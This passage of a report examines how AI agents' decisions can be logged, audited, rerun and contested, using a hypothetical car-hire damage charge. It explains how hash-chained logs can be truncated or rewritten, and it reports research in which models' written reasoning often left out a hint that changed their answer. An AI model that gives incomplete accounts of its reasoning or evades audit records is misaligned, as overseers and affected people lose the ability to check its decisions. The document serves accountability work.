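|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | In law, with the duties starting in December 2027 for most listed uses | Events over the system's lifetime, with a detailed list only for biometric identification | Makers, institutions and authorities |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, August 2026 | Text not freely available | Text not freely available |
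| prEN 18229-1 | Under approval, September 2026 | Text not freely available | Text not freely available |
| AIMS | Working-group draft, September 2026 | Seven fields, including the action but not its arguments, in tamper-evident form | Reconstructing what an agent did and with what authority |
| Sharif | Individual draft, expires 19 February 2027 | Agent's identity, type of action, outcome and trust level, in a hash chain | Meeting the AI Act's logging duty, among others |
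| Farley | Individual draft, expires 2 March 2027 | Who decided, which tool, the result and the time, with a signature | Control of access between machines |
| NIST AI 300-1 and AI 200-2 | Initial public drafts, July and August 2026 | No log fields | Documentation and evaluation |

None of the stated purposes mentions the person the decision is about. The AUDIT proposal comes closest with "user trust", but the user of an agent is normally whoever gave it the task, which in the hire-car case is the firm. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, names the intended readers of its audit evidence as "the auditor, the regulator, and the incident responder".

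### How a hash chain works

Several of these drafts require or recommend logs that are tamper-evident, meaning that someone can detect later changes to the stored entries. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The standard function, SHA-256, turns any text into a string of 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In the system that Shaw (2026) tested in *No Decision Without a Record*, the chain grows like this:

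1. The software starts from a fixed value, h₀.
2. When an event happens, the software writes it as an entry, e₁, in a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same characters.
3. It joins h₀ and e₁ end to end, calculates the hash of the result, h₁, and stores h₁ with the entry.
4. For the next event, it joins h₁ and e₂ and calculates h₂, and so on.

The general formula is

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

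where ‖ means joining end to end. To verify the chain, a checker repeats every calculation from the start and compares the results with the stored hashes.

A toy version can be worked out with pencil and paper. Instead of using SHA-256, it multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last two digits. It starts from h₀ = 10 and uses four numbers from the hire-car run.

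| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs returned | 6 | 3 × 10 + 6 = 36 | 36 |
| Damage score, in hundredths | 81 | 3 × 36 + 81 = 189 | 89 |
| Repair price, in pounds | 260 | 3 × 89 + 260 = 527 | 27 |
| Sum charged, in pounds | 380 | 3 × 27 + 380 = 461 | 61 |

Suppose someone at the vendor later changes the score to 91 so that the result no longer looks marginal. The checker then computes a hash of 99 for that entry, and the mismatch with the stored hash of 89 reveals the change.

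Now suppose the last entry, which records the charge, disappears. The remaining hashes, 36, 89 and 27, are still correct because no entry depends on the ones after it, so the chain still verifies. Security researchers call it a truncation attack when someone deliberately removes entries from the end of a log.

The vendor could also change the score to 91 and recalculate every later hash, which gives 36, 99, 57 and 51. That chain verifies too. SHA-256 is public, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can do the same with a real chain. A digital signature doesn't prevent this if the vendor holds the signing key. Both methods fail if someone outside the vendor's control has kept a copy of the last hash, 61. But that copy can't reveal an event the software never recorded.

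### Losing records in a crash

Entries can also be lost by accident. Shaw studied Oathpost, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Before each tool call, it checks the company's rules and returns one of three answers: the call may go ahead, it may not, or a person must approve it first. Shaw calls these answers decisions, but they concern what the agent may do, not whether the customer owes £380. Oathpost stores each answer in a hash chain before returning it, and returns an error if it cannot store the answer.

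In each run, Shaw sent the program 30 requests a second for 75 seconds. Shaw tested 13 kinds of fault, such as killing the database, cutting the network or filling the disk, each lasting from the 20th second to the 40th, and also a condition with no fault. Five runs of each made 70 runs and 155,946 requests, of which 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 an error and 1,668 no answer. The requesting side kept its own list of the answers it received, and Shaw compared that list with the chain. Every decision received was in the chain exactly once, the chain had no decision without a matching request, and all 70 chains passed verification.

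To check that the test could have detected a loss, Shaw killed the database five more times, with a setting that lets it confirm a write before the data reach the disk. These control runs lost 7 decisions that the requesting side had already received, at least one in each run, but every chain still verified.

The result shows that one careful design can keep its records through a crash, but Shaw built both the program and the test, and the test ran on a single laptop with only five attempts at each kind of fault. The study also assumes that the operator is honest and that every tool call passes through the program. Neither assumption is safe when the operator is the other side in a dispute. By default, the product lets a tool call run when the program does not answer, and leaves only a marker that no decision exists. Shaw's guarantee holds only where the company has switched to the strict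 setting.

Many logging systems instead respond before saving the record. Shaw cites a gateway for language models whose first background queue silently lost audit data in production, and a widely used rules engine that discards its oldest entries when its memory fills up. These systems respond first mainly for speed. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured 27,193 requests a second when the software did not wait for the disk and about 242 when it did. Waiting raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. That is a serious slowdown for a service with thousands of users, but it would hardly matter for an agent that bills one returned car at a time.

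The latest version of Sharif's format adds signed statements that a log is complete, according to Shaw. The reliability of such a statement depends on its signer's knowledge and honesty. Shaw also quotes another IETF draft, which says that "no check of records can answer" whether every action left a record.

### A recorded decision may never have been carried out

Oathpost stores its answer before sending it. If the program crashes or the connection fails between those steps, the chain contains permission for a call that never ran. No design can remove this gap entirely, because storing a record and delivering a message over an unreliable network are separate events. In Shaw's 70 runs, the chain held decisions for 287 requests that never got an answer. Another 4,548 answers, 3.6 per cent of the total, arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time the agent's software would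 have stopped waiting.

A log entry permitting a £380 charge therefore doesn't prove that the payment went through. The customer can check that on her own bank statement. An IETF draft would pair each permission with a closing record that includes a hash of the request the agent actually sent. That record would show what the agent sent, but not what the payment service did with it.

An advocate could more easily make the opposite mistake, thinking the firm stopped a charge that went through, and this could lose her the case. Oathpost has a trial mode that checks the rules without enforcing them. If a call breaks a rule in this mode, the program records "deny" as the decision and "allow" as the effective decision, and the call runs. An advocate who saw only "deny" might miss that the charge went ahead against the firm's own rules, which is some of the best evidence she could hope for.

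In a separate test of 17,810 calls, 65 were logged both as decisions and as calls that had run without one, because the agent's software had timed out and run the call while Oathpost was still recording its answer. Both entries were accurate, but anyone using such a log to show how often an agent acts without permission would first have to match them.

### Testing an institution's claims about its agent

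Institutions often answer complaints with a general claim, such as Hertz's that live staff review the images whenever a customer raises an issue. Zhao adapts a method from financial auditing to claims of this kind. A claim is checkable only if someone has settled four elements before looking at any evidence:

- the policy that the claim refers to, including its version;
- the actions and the period it covers;
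- the records that would settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails all four tests. When a claim passes, the auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is supported if the records capture every action it covers and every one of those actions follows the policy. It is contradicted if the records establish even one violation. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

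Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Its policy requires a signed-in employee to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand, and a separate authorisation server records that permission. For one email, the agent's log records that the employee clicked to confirm in the agent's own chat window. The mail system shows that the email was sent, but the authorisation server has no record of permission for it. If that server's log is complete, it contradicts the firm's claim.

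The agent's own software records the confirmation click, and that record shows only that something happened in the software's interface under the employee's account. A separate server writes the permission record before the email goes out, naming the recipient and the exact file. Neither record proves that the employee understood what she was approving.

The agent's settings may show that the firm intended an approval step, but only the record of a run shows whether that step took place.

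Zhao then proves that an agent's own log cannot be enough to support such a claim. An agent that sent only approved emails in March could have the same log as one that also sent an unapproved email and left it out. Someone who reads only the log cannot tell which happened, so any verdict of "supported" might be wrong. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because an entry that was never written affects neither. Supporting the claim requires a record that the agent does not write, such as the log of a mail system that every email must pass through. In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain on that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

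The affected person has the easier task, because a single violation contradicts a claim, while the institution must account for every action to support it. But the violation in the email example is a missing permission, and she can prove it is missing only if the log is complete. Zhao's example is invented, and nobody has yet measured how well the method works on real records.

Zhao's idea of independence is also too weak for a dispute with a customer. In the model behind the proof, records count as independent if another team in the same company writes them. That is reasonable when a firm audits its own agent, because the team running the agent cannot alter the mail system's log. But the hire-car customer faces the whole firm, along with a vendor that wants to keep the firm's business. The independent records in her case are those of the payment service and her bank, which cover only the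 money.

Suppose the hire firm says that an employee approves every damage charge. For anyone to check this, the firm would have to say that in January a signed-in employee approved each charge, for that car and that sum, before the agent took the money. The payment service could supply the list of charges, and the firm's staff system could supply the approvals. If her £380 charge is on the list but the staff system has no approval for it, the records contradict the claim, provided the staff system's log is complete. If the firm has lost that log, the claim can't be checked.

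Even when an auditor would report a case as undecidable, a dispute over it has to settle who bears the £380. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, which fell on Uber in Amsterdam and in effect on the claimants in Michigan.

### The hire-car log

If the vendor's log for that Sunday evening were set out for a reader, its main entries might look like this.

| Time | Event | Input | Result |
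|---|---|---|---|
| 19:42:09 | Tool call to the firm's image archive | Booking 7731, pick-up photographs | Six file names |
| 19:42:14 | Call to the image-comparison model, version 4.2 | Pick-up and return photographs, front left wheel | New damage, score 0.81, threshold 0.75 |
| 19:42:16 | Tool call to the contract database | Booking 7731, wheel damage | Text of the clause, waiver declined |
| 19:42:25 | Request to the language model | Photographs, score, clause | Paragraph finding the customer liable |
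| 19:42:27 | Tool call to the price list | Wheel repair, handling | £260 and £120 |
| 19:42:28 | Tool call to the payment service | £380, card on booking 7731 | Accepted |

This is far more than most of the drafts require. The table below compares it with a single payment receipt containing only the fields in Farley's draft.

| The customer's question | Receipt for the payment | Vendor's log |
|---|---|---|
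| Did the firm's system permit the agent to use the payment service, and when? | Yes | Only if the vendor also records permissions |
| How much did the agent take? | No | Yes |
| How sure was the model that the damage was new? | No | Yes, and it shows that the score only just passed the threshold |
| Which contract clause did the agent apply? | No | Yes, in the words the database returned |
| What did the pick-up photograph show? | No | The file name, which leads to the photograph |
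| Did the agent check the previous hirer's return? | No | No request appears, so probably not |
| Did an employee approve the charge? | No | No approval appears, so probably not |
| Was the scratch already there? | No | No |
| Is £120 for handling reasonable? | No | No |

The customer would have to draw conclusions about the previous return and the employee's approval from missing entries, and those conclusions are only as reliable as the log is complete. The log of the firm's image archive helps because the archive writes it, not the agent. If that log also shows a request for the pick-up photographs and none for the previous return, two separately written records indicate that the agent never checked the previous return. The firm controls the archive and could falsify its log, but the two records together are still better evidence than the vendor's word.

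The full log shows her where the investigation stopped, and so what to ask for next, but it does not prove that the scratch was old. The photographs from the previous return are not part of the run, so a rule that covered only events during the run would not require the firm to keep them.

### What is missing for someone contesting one decision

The simplest problem is finding the customer in the log. In Zhao's sample entries, the "subject" field contains the name of the employee who uses the agent, so in a similar log at the hire firm it would identify the firm or one of its staff. The customer appears in the vendor's entries only as booking 7731, among the inputs to the tool calls. A clerk who searched the log for her name would find nothing, and if the vendor had logged only AIMS's minimum fields, even the booking number might be missing. The firm could then answer her access request in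 good faith without including the log.

The standards also focus on whether the agent was allowed to act. In the hire-car run it was, because the firm had given it access to the payment service and told it to charge for new damage, so a perfect security log would record nothing unusual. Her complaint is that the agent judged the photographs badly. Two of the log fields that Surapani and colleagues recommend would be most useful to her. The inputs and outputs of each tool call show what information entered later steps. The links between each piece of information and the action it led to would show that the claim about the pick-up photograph came from the language model, not the comparison model. Surapani and colleagues say these links take the most resources to record and search.

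Surapani and colleagues also find that existing methods trace actions well inside one organisation but break down between organisations, because nobody holds all the records. In the hire-car case, each company has its own clock and reference numbers. Unless they share an identifier for the run, somebody has to match the entries by time and amount. An auditor hired by the firm can ask each company for its part of the record, but the customer has to persuade the firm to do this for her.

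Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt for each decision, stating whether the record was safely written to disk. Whoever keeps the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record, and an operator that had deleted or altered it could not do so. The prototype sends the receipt to the software that made the request, but nothing technical would stop the firm from passing it on to the customer with her notice. It would prove only that a record existed and had not changed, not that the judgement in it was sound.

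### Full records, privacy and deletion

More detailed logs would help people contest decisions, but they would also hold more personal data. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log can contain the full task, the agent's intermediate reasoning and any personal data it retrieved, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. European data protection law requires institutions to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Logging every car that returns through the gate would also record the movements of thousands of drivers who never had a dispute.

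Encrypting sensitive fields and restricting who may read them protects privacy while leaving the evidence intact. Differential privacy, which Surapani and colleagues also mention, adds random noise so that published results reveal almost nothing about any one person. That is useful for statistics on a scanner's error rate, but noise in the record of a person's own run would destroy the evidence she needs to contest the decision.

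Beshane's prototype stores hashes of the requests, not the requests themselves. A customer who had the hash of the pick-up photograph could check that the picture the firm produces months later is the one the agent used, but could not recover the picture from the hash if the firm had deleted it. Hashes also protect short pieces of data poorly, as Beshane acknowledges. Anyone who had the hash of a charge could hash every sum from £1 to £1,000 and see which one matched.

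How long institutions keep records matters at least as much as how detailed the records are. In the hire-car case, the model provider deletes its copy after thirty days. The AI Act requires at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, sets a different rule. A customer in England generally has six years to sue over a contract. Michigan's 2017 review of MiDAS covered fraud findings from as early as October 2013, which would have been impossible if the state had kept records for only six months. American rules that require lenders to keep records for 25 months, and Californian employers for four years, are closer to the time disputes take.

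Keeping everyone's full logs for six years would be hard to justify under data protection law. But an institution knows at once when it has made an adverse decision. The hire firm could keep the photographs, the score, the clause and the payment record for each customer it charges until her time to sue has run out, and within weeks delete the files of customers it did not charge. Without those deleted files, though, nobody could test whether the scanner treats similar cars differently or misses more scratches on some cars than on others. Keeping a random sample of them with the names removed would preserve part of that evidence and intrude much less on privacy.

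The customer can also act herself under Article 18 of the GDPR, which Britain has kept. It lets a person who needs her data for a legal claim ask an institution to keep them, even when the institution no longer needs them. She can send the request to the firm, which normally has to pass it on to the companies that received her data. Her request must reach them before they delete the data, so she has thirty days to save the copy held by a model provider that her notice does not name.

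## Whether an agent's decision can be rerun

Suppose the hire firm has kept the photographs, the contract clause and the vendor's log. The customer could ask how the agent reached its decision, whether it would decide the same way again, or for somebody else to decide. People describe all three as reproducing the decision, but each can reveal different errors.

In a replay, someone goes through the stored steps of the run in order, and no model decides anything. In a rerun, the agent executes again on the recorded inputs. In a fresh decision, a person or another system judges the case from the start and may look for evidence the agent didn't have.

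| Error | Replay | Rerun | Fresh decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database returned last year's damage clause | Shows the retrieved text | Repeats the error, because the agent gets the same clause | Finds it if the reviewer checks her contract |
| The agent counted a 20-millimetre mark as too long | Shows it if the log holds the measurement | Shows it only if the agent sometimes gets it right | Finds it if the reviewer checks the measurement |
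| The agent's reading of the wet photograph could have gone either way | Cannot show it | Shows it, given enough runs | Cannot show it, because it is one new judgement |
| The agent never requested the previous hirer's return photographs | Shows that the log has no request | May show it, if some runs request them | Finds the photographs if the reviewer looks for them |

A rerun that charges her again is weak support for the charge. If the clause on file is out of date, or the model always mistakes a rain-covered rim for a clean one, every rerun will repeat the error.

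### What a rerun needs

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) argues that anyone who repeats an agent's run has to say what they held fixed. In the hire-car case, the conditions of the run are split among several companies.

| Condition | In the hire-car run | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model versions | The language model, and version 4.2 of the comparison model | Model provider and vendor |
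| Instructions | The standing instructions and damage policy in force that evening | Vendor |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | Photographs, damage clause, waiver entry, prices | Firm and vendor |
| Sampling settings | The temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and any random seed | Vendor |
| Serving conditions | The software, chips and load on the servers | Model provider |

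Recorded settings can be wrong. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's Claude models, but the software had never sent that setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default one without marking this in the logs. An affected person could therefore be contesting a decision that came from the software's default and not from a model.

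In a live rerun, the agent queries its tools again, so a different result may come from the agent or from data that have changed since the first run. In a controlled rerun, the tools return saved responses, but the log has none for requests the agent didn't make the first time. This would happen if the hire-car agent asked for the previous hirer's photographs only in the second run. The people running the test need a rule for such calls before they start.

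### Why the same input can produce different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. If the temperature setting is above zero, the software chooses among the likely tokens partly at random. At zero it always takes the most probable one, which should produce the same text every time but often doesn't in practice.

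The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

A server processes many users' requests together in batches to save time, and the batch size affects how the chips group their additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason that answers vary at temperature zero. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a hire-car customer's result could depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

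The lab, an AI company, gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In total, the 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers.

Rounding matters most when no next token is close to certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities shift negligibly across chips and batch sizes when they are near 0 or 1, but significantly when they are between 0.2 and 0.8. The number and type of chips can also change answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The problem is worse in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, because a small early difference can change the rest of the reasoning.

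### How often the decision changes

Most differences in wording do not change the decision. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that an institution needs the same result wherever variation would affect the process, not identical text from every run. In *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), changing only the load on a server changed the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5 per cent. In the consumer-complaint tests of *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, GPT-4o-mini was given 3,600 texts a second time, unchanged and at temperature zero, and made the same decision in 97.2 per cent of cases.

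Agents vary more in how they reach a decision than in the decision itself. Khatchadourian (2026, *DFAH-Bench*) ran agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented financial cases, such as a suspicious transaction that the agent could dismiss, investigate or escalate. On average, 94 to 95 per cent of the runs of a case reached the most common decision for that case, but only 45 to 52 per cent followed the most common path, meaning the same tool calls with the same inputs and results.

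The second figure includes harmless differences, such as a reworded note to a supervisor, but some differences changed the evidence the agent found. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated in all three runs. In one run, it worded its search for earlier fixes slightly differently and found nothing, while in the other two it found a record of 50 similar cases. A hire-car agent could likewise miss a photograph if it worded its archive search differently.

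A fixed procedure removes much of this variation, though any errors in the procedure would also repeat. On a task in which the agent always had to consult the same four sources, two small open-weight models repeated their decisions and tool calls exactly across eight runs, apart from one case excluded because of formatting errors.

Agreement between reruns also does not show that their logs are complete. In another test, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the logs of 48 runs, and the logs still agreed with one another perfectly.

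### Making a model repeat itself

Engineers can now remove the effect of batches. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the additions always happen in the same order, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman then matched. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, a program for serving language models.

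Modes that give repeatable answers run more slowly, which has kept them out of everyday use. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could cut output for everyone sharing its batch by 56 per cent. It proposes running the fast version, checking the answer, and redoing it where it differs from the repeatable one. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the size and shape of the batch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has built repeatable calculations into its systems with little overhead, to help with debugging and training.

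Detent, published in November 2026, takes 4 to 17 per cent longer per token than normal serving, while the deterministic modes of two common serving programs take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Xin and colleagues write a model's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B),

where x is the prompt, s the random seed, M the model, D the serving software and hardware, T the settings Detent fixes in advance, and B the state of the batch. Detent makes y independent of B. The other terms still have to match, so an institution that wants to rerun a decision in two years must save the software version, the chip type and T as well as the prompt.

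A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can therefore no longer say that repeatable answers are too expensive, but one that uses a hosted model needs its provider to offer a mode that gives them.

### When the model has gone

Providers withdraw older models, usually well before the end of the six years an English customer has to sue over a contract. They may also change how a hosted model runs while it is still available. *NovaFabric* (2026), the October manual for a recording tool of the same name, describes repeating a prompt on a hosted model a month later as "a new experiment" and does not promise exact repetition.

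A replay still works after a model is no longer available, because it needs only the stored steps. A rerun on the provider's newer model is closer to a fresh decision. If the newer model finds the pick-up photograph too unclear to justify a charge, the customer has a reason to ask for a review, but the firm can reply that the newer model is more cautious. If the newer model also decides to charge, that does not show that the first decision was sound.

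Some institutions can avoid the problem. For example, a vendor can keep version 4.2 of its own image-comparison model, and a firm that uses an open-weight language model can keep a copy of the weights. Only the provider can do this with a closed model. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that does not by itself let a customer, or the firm that charged her, run them.

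### Two tools for sealing runs

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes in *NovaFabric* how the tool records an agent's model calls, tool calls and side effects in a signed file, or capsule. It then offers four modes:

- Forensic mode executes nothing and displays the record, so it is a replay.
- Mocked mode executes the agent's software again but supplies the model's stored answers. It tests the software around the model, not the model's judgement.
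- Exact mode calls the same model again, and refuses to start if the recorded conditions are not available.
- Semantic mode calls a model that may be different and compares the meaning of the answers.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested NovaFabric's mocked mode on ten recorded tasks. None of the runs contacted a live model, but only two finished within five minutes. The other eight got stuck trying to reach real machines over the network because NovaFabric did not supply the stored tool results. At one stage, NovaFabric also wrongly reported that it had supplied them.

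According to the October manual, the software now supplies stored results for some kinds of tool and stops with an error if the agent makes a call that the capsule cannot match. By default, however, it keeps only hashes of certain tool results, not the results themselves.

A careless rerun of the hire-car agent would charge the customer's card another £380. NovaFabric guards against this by sorting tools by their effects, and it needs the operator's explicit permission to run any tool that acts on the outside world.

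*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) seals each of an agent's actions in a hash chain, but does not rerun the agent. It regularly publishes a hash covering the latest entries on a public blockchain, which gives outsiders a copy of the hash that a dishonest vendor could not rewrite. In a simulated log of 10,000 events, the researchers edited, deleted and reordered entries and created rival versions of the log, at ten positions for each attack. The full system detected every attempt, while the hash chain alone missed changes to the last entry and all the rival versions. The researchers estimate that publishing the hashes costs about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain.

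Both tools have the same limits as other logs. The recorder may miss an action, and whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key can seal a false capsule, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges.

### Fifty reruns of the hire-car agent

Suppose a court-appointed expert gets the vendor to rerun the agent 50 times on the recorded inputs, with the original model and settings, normal variation in server load, and the payment service disconnected. The agent decides to charge the customer in 34 runs. In the other 16, it finds the pick-up photograph too unclear and decides not to charge.

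The observed rate of charging is p̂ = 34/50 = 0.68. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the underlying rate from a limited number of trials, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With n = 50 and z = 1.96 (for 95 per cent confidence), the interval is (0.718 ± 0.135)/1.077, or 0.54 to 0.79. If the expert could rerun the agent indefinitely, it would probably charge her between 54 and 79 per cent of the time.

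By the same reasoning as for disagreement among equally good models, a run picked at random has at least about a 0.32 probability of being wrong, the share of runs in the minority. Allowing for sampling error, that minimum is between 0.21 and 0.46. Whether she paid £380 depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for a person to review the charge.

The count does not show whether the scratch was new, because all 50 runs used the same photograph of the wet rim. The 68 per cent measures how often the agent charges on this file, not the probability that she caused the damage. If the previous hirer's return photographs show the scratch, all 34 charges were wrong.

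The number of reruns matters, as does who chooses it. An agent that charges 68 per cent of the time has a 31 per cent chance (0.68³) of charging in three runs out of three. A firm could stop after three such runs and report that they all agreed. Even 50 charges in 50 runs would be consistent with an underlying rate as low as 93 per cent. The expert should therefore fix the number in advance and report every run, including those that failed.

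This test would be useless if the server always gave the same answer to the same input, because all 50 runs would match even if a different batch would have reversed the original judgement. The expert would then have to vary something that should not matter, such as the order of the photographs or the wording of the instructions. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, reversing the order of the possible remedies shifted one model's probabilities nearly three times as much as scoring the same text twice did.

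### Whether the agent's own reasons will do instead

Rerunning the decision is expensive, and the customer could skip the 50 runs if the explanation the agent has already written were a reliable account of what drove the result.

Experiments suggest that a model's written reasoning often leaves out something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, and the percentages may no longer hold, so a firm that wants to rely on its agent's reasons would need to run a similar test on the model it uses.

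The complaint study supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o-mini gave slightly more generous remedies to complaints written in the style of college-educated people than to the same complaints written in the style of people who had finished only high school. When the researcher asked it to label the writers, it called 92 per cent of them college-educated. Its decisions therefore varied with differences in style that its labels mostly missed, and a complainant who asked how educated it thought she was would learn little about why it offered her no remedy.

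Both tools described above leave out the model's internal reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that reasoning traces vary between providers and versions, may contain private or proprietary information, and may be covered by contracts that forbid customers to log them. They instead record the action the model proposed. This makes the log more stable, but the hire-car customer would lose a useful lead, the sentence claiming that the mark was absent at pick-up.

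She can use that sentence without knowing whether it caused the charge. Khatchadourian separates the question of whether the evidence supports a decision from whether the agent gives the same result each time. If the pick-up photograph doesn't support the claim, the firm has charged her on an unsupported statement. To learn whether the photograph caused the charge, the expert would have to rerun the agent with a clear picture in its place and see whether the charge changed.

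### Proving that the institution followed its rule

Some institutions will refuse to let outsiders rerun anything because their rules are secret. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed a way to check them anyway. Their concern was procedural regularity, which means that an institution fixes its rule in advance and applies the same rule to everyone. The hire firm could demonstrate this for its comparison model as follows:

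1. Before it inspects any cars, the firm joins its rule, including the threshold of 0.75, to a long random number and publishes the hash of the result. This is a cryptographic commitment: the firm cannot later swap the rule without detection, and nobody can work out the rule from the hash. The random number stops outsiders from finding the threshold by trial and error.
2. When it charges the customer, it commits in the same way to the photographs and the score.
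3. It sends her a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data her computer can check. The proof shows that the committed rule, applied to the committed photographs, produces a charge, and reveals nothing else about the rule.
4. If a court later orders the firm to reveal the rule, the published hash shows whether it is the original one.

This would expose a firm that lowered its threshold for her or rewrote its policy after she complained, but not a bad rule or a bad photograph. A proof can show that the model produced 0.81 and that 0.81 exceeds the threshold, even if rain hides the rim in the picture.

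For a language model, the rule includes billions of weights, and the proof has to cover every calculation that uses them. In tests on ordinary processors, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reported 104 seconds to prove the calculation for a 16-token text with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, and 526 seconds with GPT-2 Large. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, using an earlier system called zkLLM. Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds.

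*Sable* (2026) has since cut proving time sharply. It reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token on a 32-billion-weight model, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM on a smaller model, though some of the gain comes from a faster chip. At *Sable*'s rate, proving 1,000 tokens would take roughly 15 to 24 seconds, a tolerable delay for a firm that proves only its adverse decisions. Its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so they do not guarantee that the model stays secret. A competing system, FlashProve, has zero-knowledge proofs and runs at a similar rate on texts of 1,024 tokens.

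*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method that takes less computation because it checks only a sample of the calculation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along one path through the model. The customer can check them in about 12 milliseconds, but the provider also has to disclose the weights used along that path.

All these systems prove a model's calculation, but in the hire-car run the customer would also need proof that the archive returned the right photographs and that the price list was current.

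## Who should receive the decision record, and in what form

A firm can keep a complete, sealed log of every run and still send its customers two-line notices. Reformers disagree about who should see more of the record. Some would have the institution send it to the affected person with the notice. Others would require her to ask for it, let her question the system, or show the record to an advocate or a regulator. Under another proposal, the institution keeps the records but loses any dispute in which it cannot produce them. That rule has the most data because European bodies that settle disputes with social media platforms have applied it thousands of times.

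### Sending the record with the notice

The statement of reasons required by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, is the closest thing now in force to a record that people receive without asking. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 requires it to tell the user which facts it relied on, which law or rule it applied, whether software found the post or made the decision, and how to appeal. But the platform does not have to attach the post, so the user may learn what she supposedly did without being able to check it. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, found that platforms give incomplete feedback and omit reference numbers, which makes it nearly impossible to follow up a decision or preserve evidence.

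Under the Australian government's guidance on AI, agencies should notify people whenever AI "materially influenced" an action with a legal or significant effect on them. This applies even when software handled only one part or made a recommendation, so having a person sign off at the end would not remove the duty, though it can under the GDPR. Agencies should also have someone who can answer questions about the system in court. The notice should be clear and include review rights, but the guidance does not mention enclosing evidence.

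*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes short, plain-language letters giving reasons for decisions with serious consequences, as well as public rulebooks and a log of changes to them. If a hire-car customer complains in April about a charge from January, the log would help her by showing which rules applied in January. The letter is partly a substitute for an explanation of the individual decision when nobody can give one, and a good letter could satisfy her without giving her anything to check.

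### Evidence or explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues against relying on software that explains a machine-learning model's output after the fact. Its argument counts against using such explanations as the default record, even though they are easy to generate. For one refused loan, one tool may put most of the weight on income and another on address, and changing a tool's settings can change its answer. Usually nothing establishes which explanation is right. An engineer debugging her own model can live with that because she wants to find the fault. A bank facing a complaint has an interest in defending its decision, and it chooses the tool and the settings. The paper concludes that these explanations cannot achieve the aims of transparency laws, and that lawmakers should look for other means.

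Huang and Grote accept that the two sides are adversaries but would keep explanations and let the affected person choose the questions. They also reject a gentler remedy from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who want institutions to give whichever explanation best conveys why the system decided as it did. In Huang and Grote's example, the smallest change that would have got Kenji, a rejected job applicant, hired is one more year of experience, but he would also have been hired if he were white. An honest account of the main reason might mention only the experience, and Kenji needs to know that his race also mattered.

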